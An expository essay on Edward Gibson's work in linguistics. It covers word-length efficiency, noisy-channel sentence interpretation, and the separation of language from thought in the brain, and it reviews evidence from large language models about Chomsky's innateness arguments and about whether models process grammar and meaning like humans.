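The linguist George Zipf observed in the 1930s that frequent words tend to be short. Piantadosi, Harry Tily and Gibson proposed in 2011 that a word's length depends more on its predictability. Of two equally common words, the one that listeners can usually guess from context should be shorter, because a speaker can shorten it with little risk of being misunderstood. To test this, they estimated each word's surprisal, a measure of how unpredictable it is given the words just before it, and averaged this over all the word's occurrences. In all 11 languages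 they tested, average surprisal correlated more strongly with word length than frequency did.

The result has not held up well. Stephan Meylan and Thomas Griffiths revisited it in 2021 and mostly found no clear evidence for it, according to Koplenig and colleagues (2022) in *Testing the relationship between word length, frequency, and predictability*. When researchers kept only words that also appear in dictionaries and film subtitles, predictability still predicted word length better than frequency did in English and French, but not in the other nine languages. German, Italian and Russian did show the advantage in a different collection of texts. Petrini and colleagues (2026), in *The optimality of word lengths*, consider Zipf's original law the stronger of the two. The general idea of efficiency survives, because short forms for common words save effort, but the evidence that context shapes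 word length beyond frequency is weak.

Chomsky has long cited ambiguity as a sign that language is not built for communication. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, argued that ambiguity makes communication more efficient. If context tells the listener which meaning a speaker intends, the speaker need not spell it out, and a language can use its short, easy words for several meanings. "Water", for example, can mean a drink or the act of watering plants. The argument removes Chomsky's objection by showing that an efficient code would contain ambiguity, but it does not show that ambiguity arose for this reason.

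### Understanding despite errors

People misspeak and mishear, so a code for communication also has to survive mistakes. Noisy-channel comprehension applies an idea from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of information: listeners work out what a speaker meant on the assumption that the words they received may contain errors. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rational Sentence Interpretation in Mandarin Chinese*, state the rule as follows:

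P(intended | heard) ∝ P(intended) × P(intended → heard)

The first factor is the prior probability that someone would want to say the sentence. The second is the probability that errors would turn it into the one the listener heard.

Take "The mother gave the candle the daughter." Literally, the candle receives the daughter. The speaker may have meant that, or may have meant "gave the candle to the daughter" and dropped "to". Suppose, with invented numbers, that people want to express the sensible meaning 1,000 times as often as the odd one, and that they drop "to" once in 1,000 times:

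```
Intended meaning              Prior   ×  Error      =  Weight
Candle receives daughter          1   ×  about 1    =  1
Daughter receives candle      1,000   ×  1/1,000    =  1
```

The two meanings are equally likely. But a speaker who meant "The ball was kicked by the girl" would have had to drop two words to produce "The ball kicked the girl." With the same numbers, the weight of the sensible meaning falls to one thousandth, so the listener should take the sentence literally.

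Gibson, Leon Bergen and Piantadosi tested this in 2013 with questions such as "Did the daughter receive something?" Participants chose the sensible meaning about 30 to 50 percent of the time when one missing or extra word could explain the sentence, but less than 10 percent of the time when it took two. MIT News gives the example "Onto the cat jumped a table", which people almost always took literally.

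Participants also repaired "gave the candle the daughter" more often than "gave the daughter to the candle", which has an extra "to". Gibson's explanation is that a speaker can drop only a word that is already in the sentence, whereas an added word could be any of thousands, so any particular addition is less likely. In a 2017 study, listeners took implausible sentences literally less often when the speaker had a foreign accent, as they should if they expect such speakers to make more errors.

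Till Poppels and Roger Levy found a gap in the model in 2016. "The package fell from the floor to the table" needs two deletions and two insertions to make sense, yet people often understood it to mean that the package fell from the table to the floor. Listeners must therefore also consider that a speaker may have swapped two words. But then they should also swap "ball" and "girl" in "The ball kicked the girl", and they hardly ever do. The model now treats swaps across the main verb as unlikely, perhaps because a speaker would notice such a mistake before making it.

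This revision looks ad hoc, so it matters that the revised model did well in a new language, Mandarin. Zhan and colleagues found the most repairs when adding or removing one element was enough to fix the sentence, fewer when the fix required a swap across a preposition, and the fewest when it required a swap across the main verb.

Researchers still disagree about when the repair happens. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* describes a rival view, in which readers first understand the sentence correctly and go wrong only when they answer the question. Newer work studies errors people actually make, such as "The gift for the children are under the bed". As its title indicates, *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics* links listeners' corrections to how often speakers make each kind of mistake.

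Gibson has used the same reasoning to explain word order. About 47 percent of languages put the subject first, then the object, then the verb, and people who describe events with gestures alone tend to use that order too. Another 41 percent, including English, put the verb in the middle. If a listener misses one of the two nouns in such a language, the position of the other still shows its role. "Girl kicked" means the girl kicked someone, and "kicked girl" means someone kicked her. With the verb at the end, both would be "girl kicked".

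### Thinking without the language network

Even if language is designed for efficient communication, people might also think in it, so Fedorenko and colleagues studied the brain to find out whether they do. The exact position of the language areas varies from person to person, so researchers locate them in each participant. They scan the participant reading or hearing sentences, and again with a control that looks or sounds similar but is not language, such as a string of made-up words. The areas that respond more to the sentences are that person's language network. They respond to speech, writing and sign, during both production and understanding, and to both word meanings and sentence structure.

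Once the researchers have located the language areas, they can measure how those areas respond during other tasks. The areas respond little or not at all when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, hold things in working memory, read computer code or consider what someone else is thinking. Other networks, some of them nearby, handle these tasks. Pictures of events do activate the language areas, though less than descriptions of the same events do. But people with severe language loss can still understand such pictures, so activity in these areas does not mean that a task depends on them.

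Brain damage provides the more direct test. People with global aphasia have lost most of their ability to produce and understand language, usually after a stroke. Some can still do arithmetic, reason about causes and work out what another person believes. Zimmer (2024) also lists algebra and chess. Conversely, people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome can have an intellectual disability but a near-typical command of words and grammar.

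A newer study found evidence that logic in particular is separate from language. Hope Kean, Fedorenko and the aphasia researcher Rosemary Varley tested two stroke patients with severe language loss (Michalowski, 2026, *Separating logic and language*). The patients saw pairs of number lists and had to find the rule that turned one into the other, such as reversing the order or removing every number above a certain value, then apply it to new lists. They also completed patterns of shapes. The patients did as well as a control group and could explain the rules with gestures or a sketch. Brain scans of healthy adults showed that logical reasoning did not draw on their language areas.

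Two patients are enough to show that such reasoning is possible without working language, but they had used language for most of their lives and may have learned to reason with its help. Deaf children who grow up without sign language are a better test of whether people can learn to reason without language. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, these children can learn mathematics and build chains of cause and effect, although some kinds of reasoning develop late. The delay is hard to interpret because a child without language also misses most of what other people could teach.

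### Chomsky's view, inner speech and useful tools

Chomsky sees language as primarily a system for building thoughts, and speaking them aloud as secondary. Watumull defends a version of this view in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, a reply to the 2024 paper. He argues that language, like art, is not for anything, and that it creates thoughts instead of expressing them.

The argument depends heavily on what counts as language. Fedorenko and colleagues identify the language network with the abstract system that Chomsky and his co-authors described in 2002. A follower of Chomsky could reply that the system that builds thoughts lies elsewhere in the brain. The scans would then not count against this view, but no other evidence would either until someone specified where that system is.

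The evidence from efficiency is easier to dispute. Fedorenko and colleagues grant that communication is not the only possible explanation for some of these features. Short links between words, for instance, would also save effort for someone who used sentences only to think.

Inner speech, which seems to many people the plainest evidence that they think in words, varies in amount from person to person. Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan (2024) compared adults who reported a lot of it with those who reported very little. Those who reported little were worse at remembering words and at judging whether words rhyme, but no worse at switching between tasks. This suggests that inner speech helps with some tasks and that people can manage others without it, though the groups were based on self-reports.

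The most serious objection is that language can improve thinking without being necessary for it. The best example comes from Gibson's own fieldwork. The Pirahã understand exact matching without number words but cannot keep track of eight spools once the spools are out of sight. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that symbols are what help, and that these need not be words. They point out that "9" works as well as "nine", and that arithmetic does not activate the language areas. That answer works for people who grew up with written numerals. But most of the Tsimane' adults in the 2022 study had little schooling, and the symbols available to them were spoken words. In the harder tasks, they could match quantities exactly only up to about the number they could count to.

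## What large language models show about grammar and meaning

For most of his career, Gibson drew his evidence about language from people. He has since also drawn it from large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text. He argues that LLMs have learned English grammar from text alone, which Chomsky had said was impossible, and that they may learn a simple dependency grammar. His published comments on AI are about language, not the risks of the technology.

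### A theory that is too big

In *Syntax*, Gibson calls LLMs the best current models of human language because they cover so much of it. He asked ChatGPT for a story in which a young Canadian girl uses a hockey stick to become prime minister, and got two paragraphs of fluent English. LLMs are better than any grammar written by linguists at predicting what English speakers will accept.

Gibson counts an LLM as a theory because it explains known facts and predicts new ones. But a good theory explains a lot with few principles, while LLMs have an enormous number of parameters and are hard to inspect. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he wanted "a smaller theory than that".

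Gibson thinks LLMs come closest to construction grammar, in which speakers store many pairings of form and meaning, from single words to whole sentence patterns. Adele Goldberg, a leading proponent, gives the example "Can we vulture your table?" Listeners understand the noun "vulture" as a verb because they know the pattern in which someone does something to something. Gibson believes that dependencies connect the words within such patterns. In *Dependency syntax as the simplest theory of grammar* (2026), he speculates that LLMs pick up these dependencies from the language they encounter, much as children do.

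### The poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky's case for innate grammar rests on an argument called the poverty of the stimulus: children hear too little evidence to learn parts of grammar, so they must be born with them. His best-known example concerns questions like this one:

```
Statement:  The boy who is walking away is kicking a ball.
Right:      Is the boy who is walking away ____ kicking a ball?
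Wrong:      Is the boy who ____ walking away is kicking a ball?
```

A child who hears only questions like "Is the boy kicking a ball?" could infer that English forms them by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, or by moving the auxiliary of the main clause. Only a question with another clause inside its subject can show which rule is right. Chomsky thought a person might never hear such a question. Since English speakers still agree on the second rule, he concluded that children are born expecting rules to depend on sentence structure. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz later found that such questions do occur, though rarely.

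In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama had 30 children aged three to five put such questions to a doll of the *Star Wars* character Jabba the Hutt. No child said "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?", which seems to support Chomsky. But the younger half got 50 of 81 questions wrong, most often by repeating the verb: "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" Gibson asks why children would find this so hard if they were born with the rule. His own account, that children learn the question version of "is" later than the ordinary one, does not fully explain the repeated verb either. In 2008 Ben Ambridge and colleagues found that children sometimes make the error that Crain and Nakayama never saw.

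Gibson's main reply is that the puzzle arises only if speakers form questions by moving words in statements. If "is" has a separate question version, the speaker starts with that, adds the subject and then the rest, and never has to choose which "is" to move. He supports this with words that have only one of the two versions. English speakers say "Aren't I invited?" but not "I aren't invited", and "I better go" but not "Better I go?" The two versions can also differ in meaning. "Shall I open the window?" is an offer, but "I shall open the window" is not.

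Defenders of movement can add special rules, as Chomsky did for the "did" in "Did Ollie chase the squirrel?" Gibson told MIT News that he sees no need for transformations until someone shows they are necessary. The exceptions show that speakers learn facts about individual words, but a general rule could still cover the other auxiliaries. Gibson's own grammar has such a rule, which pairs each ordinary version with a question version.

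The book also discusses "islands", phrases that a speaker supposedly cannot take a word out of to form a question. Chomsky explained them by an innate limit on movement, which should apply equally to every construction. But in 2020 Anne Abeillé, Gibson and others found that people accept "a sportscar, of which the color delighted the baseball player" more readily than "Of which sportscar did the color delight the baseball player?", although both take a phrase out of the subject. Gibson attributes the difference to each construction's purpose. A question puts its opening phrase in focus, which conflicts with a subject's usual role as background.

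### Does movement make a grammar unlearnable?

Gibson agrees with Chomsky that a grammar with movement is hard to learn, and treats this as a reason to reject movement. Suppose a child knows the words of a sentence and has to work out how they connect. In a three-word sentence, any of the words can be the root, and each choice allows three trees, which makes nine. In general, n words allow nⁿ⁻¹ trees. If each word may also have moved once, it has n possible starting places, including the place where it now stands. That multiplies the total by nⁿ:

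| Words in the sentence | Structures without movement | Structures with movement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 243 |
| 4 | 64 | 16,384 |
| 5 | 625 | 1,953,125 |

By these figures, unrestricted movement makes the search much larger, but it doesn't necessarily make learning impossible. By the same formula, a ten-word sentence has a billion structures even without movement, and children don't try them all. Gibson suggests that they learn the structure of smaller pieces first, and a child learning a grammar with movement could do the same. The size of the search also doesn't determine whether a learner will succeed, since the learner in "Triggers" could get stuck with only eight grammars to choose from.

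The count also allows any word to move anywhere, which no serious theory does. If only the first word can have moved, as in a simple yes-no question, five words allow 3,125 structures instead of nearly two million. Gibson could fairly ask how the child knows that restriction. Chomsky would answer that it is innate, so the two agree that movement needs limits but disagree about whether children are born with them. In a footnote, Gibson accepts that children may be able to learn movement rules.

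Programs that learn provide better evidence. Amy Perfors and colleagues compared grammars by how simple they are and how well they fit what children hear, and a grammar with separate rules for statements and questions did better than several alternatives. Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi (2022) built a learner that starts with very little, looks for the simplest way to generate the sentences it receives, and arrives at suitable grammars from few examples. Its success also weakens a famous mathematical result by E. Mark Gold (1967), which some textbooks cite as proof that grammar is unlearnable. Gold's proof allows a teacher to withhold crucial examples for any length of time, which parents don't do.

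### Do language models refute Chomsky?

Piantadosi, Gibson's former student, argued in 2023 that large language models are evidence against Chomsky's view that some grammatical principles are innate. The models begin without any of these principles and still learn to produce complex sentences that nobody has written before. In the same year, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in the *New York Times* that such programs cannot explain the rules of English. They wrote that a program might, for example, take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to anyone. Gibson replies that most English speakers can't explain the rules either, and that ChatGPT used the construction correctly when people tried it.

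Two replies to Piantadosi raised harder problems. Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz objected that children learn from several orders of magnitude less language than LLMs do, and that how children manage this was the original question. They also argued that a scientific theory has to explain as well as predict. Roni Katzir argued that an LLM does not separate ungrammatical sentences from merely improbable ones, and that nothing in its design explains why human languages have so much in common. Gibson partly concedes the point about explanation when he says that LLMs are too big to be good theories.

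He is less willing to concede the point about data, and told MIT News that models learn language well "even with human-like quantities of data". LLMs typically train on hundreds of billions of words, while a child hears perhaps 100 million by early adolescence. In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, teams trained models on at most 100 million words, and the best came close to much larger models on tests of grammar. Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald (2024) removed all phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a corpus of this size. Models trained on the rest still scored such phrases higher than altered versions, apparently because they had generalised from common phrases such as "a few days".

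Other results support Chomsky. Aditya Yedetore and colleagues (2023) trained networks on transcripts of adults talking to children, then tested them on questions like the one about the boy. The networks behaved more as if the rule were to move the first auxiliary, a mistake children seldom make. Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Katzir (2024) looked at sentences such as "Which paper did you file without reading?", in which both verbs lack an object. Models with child-sized training data did badly on such constructions, but one improved considerably when the researchers added artificial examples, which suggests that ordinary input contains too few.

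What small models can learn therefore depends on the construction. Children still learn language much faster and more efficiently than LLMs, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*. But children also see what people are talking about and can ask for things, so a network's failure to learn from text alone does not prove that grammar is innate. Successful networks are not blank slates either. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) reports Marco Baroni's argument that the mathematical structure of these networks already helps them acquire language. LLMs refute the claim that no general learner could acquire English grammar from examples, but it is still unknown whether one could do so from what a child hears.

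Chomsky and his co-authors also wrote that languages no human could learn are as easy for LLMs to learn as real ones. Julie Kallini, Richard Futrell, Mahowald and others tested this in 2024 by training GPT-2, a small early LLM, on English and on distorted versions of it. Some versions had shuffled words, and others had rules that depended on counting, such as placing a verb's ending four words after the verb. GPT-2 learned ordinary English more efficiently. Imry Ziv, Lan, Chemla and Katzir repeated the comparison with more languages and more distortions, and found that GPT-2 usually learned the real and impossible versions about equally well. The first result refutes the strongest form of Chomsky's claim, but the second makes it doubtful that such models share human limits on what a language can be.

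*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) traces Chomsky's criticism of LLMs to his views on the origin of the language faculty, and separates these from his formal analysis of sentences. A linguist could reject those views and still accept the formal analysis, so even a decisive result about innateness would not settle whether grammar involves movement.

### Are there dependency trees inside the models?

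Gibson's suggestion that LLMs learn dependencies relies mainly on work by John Hewitt and Christopher Manning (2019). They studied the language model BERT, which represents each word of a sentence as a long list of numbers, or vector. They looked for a single matrix B that would make distances between these vectors match distances in the dependency tree:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

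Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors of the two words. Once B is known, connecting the words that are closest together gives a tree. For one long sentence from the *Wall Street Journal*, this tree matched the human annotators' tree except for one link. In "by the newly created RTC", it attached "by" to "the" instead of "RTC".

The match is impressive because some of the links span many words. But Hewitt and Manning fitted B to dependency trees, so the method could hardly have found anything else. It can't show that BERT lacks phrase structure, especially since Gibson himself says that one can usually translate between dependency trees and phrase structure. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds that later studies of newer models had more mixed results, with nearby words interfering with the representation of structure.

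A tree that researchers can recover from a model may also play no part in its output. Gibson asked whether LLMs use these structures for meaning and answered, "Probably, but we don't know." In 2021, Mycal Tucker, Peng Qian and Roger Levy tested models based on BERT by changing their representations and checking whether the output changed too. They found evidence that some of these models use something like distance in a tree. That supports Gibson's idea for those models, but it does not show that LLMs in general work with a dependency grammar.

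### Do models struggle with the same sentences as people?

In the 2024 podcast, Gibson said that LLMs fail at centre embedding "exactly the same way as humans". He was referring to a task in which people complete a sentence beginning "The book which the author who". The sentence needs three verbs, but people leave one out about 60 percent of the time. Gibson considers a model better if it fails too, because he wants "a model of humans".

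Strong models no longer fail like people on sentences with double centre embedding, such as "The boy that the cat the dog scared liked laughed", at least when the task is to understand them. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, tested people and 31 models on these and six other kinds of difficult sentence. People correctly answered 32.3 percent of the questions about double centre embeddings, such as "Who did the dog scare?", while OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 answered 98 percent correctly. The conditions were harder for people, who saw each word for less than half a second and could not look back. But listening is hard for the same reason, since listeners cannot go back to earlier words, whereas a model always has them available.

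Sentences that mislead the reader, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", gave a different result. GPT-5 scored 46.8 percent on these when set to reason only briefly, while people scored 25.8 percent. More reasoning greatly improved GPT-5's answers. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that large models have plenty of working memory but, like people, find it hard to discard a wrong interpretation.

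Reading times show the difference in memory more directly. Nusbaumer, de-Dios-Flores and colleagues (2026), in *STRUCTURALCOST*, had 475 people read sentences such as "The violinist leaves the stage", with various phrases between "violinist" and "leaves". They then used surprisal from four small models, one of them a simple word-sequence counter, to predict how much each phrase would slow people down at "leaves":

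| Phrase after "The violinist" | Observed slowdown (ms) | Predicted slowdown (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| in the large orchestra | 22 | −1.8 to 1.0 |
| that followed the conductor | 49 | −2.1 to 0.0 |
| that the conductor followed | 93 | −1.4 to 2.0 |
| that followed the conductor that worked in the orchestra | 14 | −3.2 to −0.2 |
| that the conductor that the whole orchestra admired followed | 63 | −0.9 to 1.7 |

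The predictions are far too small, and many have the wrong sign. Larger models of the same families did not match human reading at the verb any better, though none was close in size to current LLMs. The human results are also a problem for Gibson, because people read "leaves" faster after two embedded clauses than after one. Nusbaumer and colleagues suggest that readers get used to the structure within the sentence. Readers may also have given up on understanding the sentence, but a technical error means there is no record of which sentences each person understood.

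Surprisal normally predicts only a tenth to a thirtieth of the slowdown when people read misleading sentences. In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 further on human reading times, and it then predicted the slowdown in sentences it had not seen. The same training did not help it predict difficulties that researchers attribute to memory.

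Gibson was therefore wrong to expect LLMs to share the human difficulty with long links between words, but the reason they don't supports his older theory. If long links are hard for people because memory fades, a system that keeps every earlier word available should handle them easily.

### Form without meaning?

Gibson also claimed in 2024 that LLMs have mastered the form of language but probably not its meaning. His example was the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, then opens a different door, always an empty one. The contestant should now switch to the remaining door, which wins two times out of three. Gibson changed the puzzle so that the contestant has picked door one and already knows the prize is there. By his account, LLMs still recommended switching, even after he explained the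 mistake.

Fridman objected that a few such anecdotes can't show how often a model understands. Gibson, who had himself criticised linguists for relying on a handful of examples, answered that he was concluding only that the models work differently from people, because people don't make this error.

People do make similar errors, though. Amouyal and colleagues also tested "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored", which literally means that one can ignore any head injury, however trivial. Most people take it to mean the opposite, because that makes more sense. Only 28 percent of people answered according to the literal meaning, compared with 83 percent for GPT-5. Under Gibson's noisy-channel theory, this can be reasonable because a listener who hears something very unlikely should suspect a mistake. An LLM trained on thousands of examples of the standard Monty Hall problem may likewise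 treat the altered version as a garbled copy. But unlike a person, the LLM kept its answer after the explanation.

AI systems have since proved major open theorems in mathematics. A system cannot produce a correct new proof just by repeating familiar wording, so form without meaning is no longer a good description of what AI can do.

A narrower version of the distinction survives. In 2024 Mahowald, Fedorenko and others separated formal competence, the knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to use language to reason and act in the world. They argued that learning to predict the next word teaches formal competence well, but that functional competence needs something more. Developers have since added training that rewards correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. These systems' success fits that argument but does not prove it, because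 the models were also larger and trained on more text.

Language and reasoning are separate enough in people that some stroke patients can reason with almost no language. In 2024, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for a similar division in LLMs, using the method that locates the language network in the brain. They found units that responded more to sentences than to strings of made-up words, and switching these units off badly damaged the models' language. Only some of the models had comparable units specialised for reasoning.
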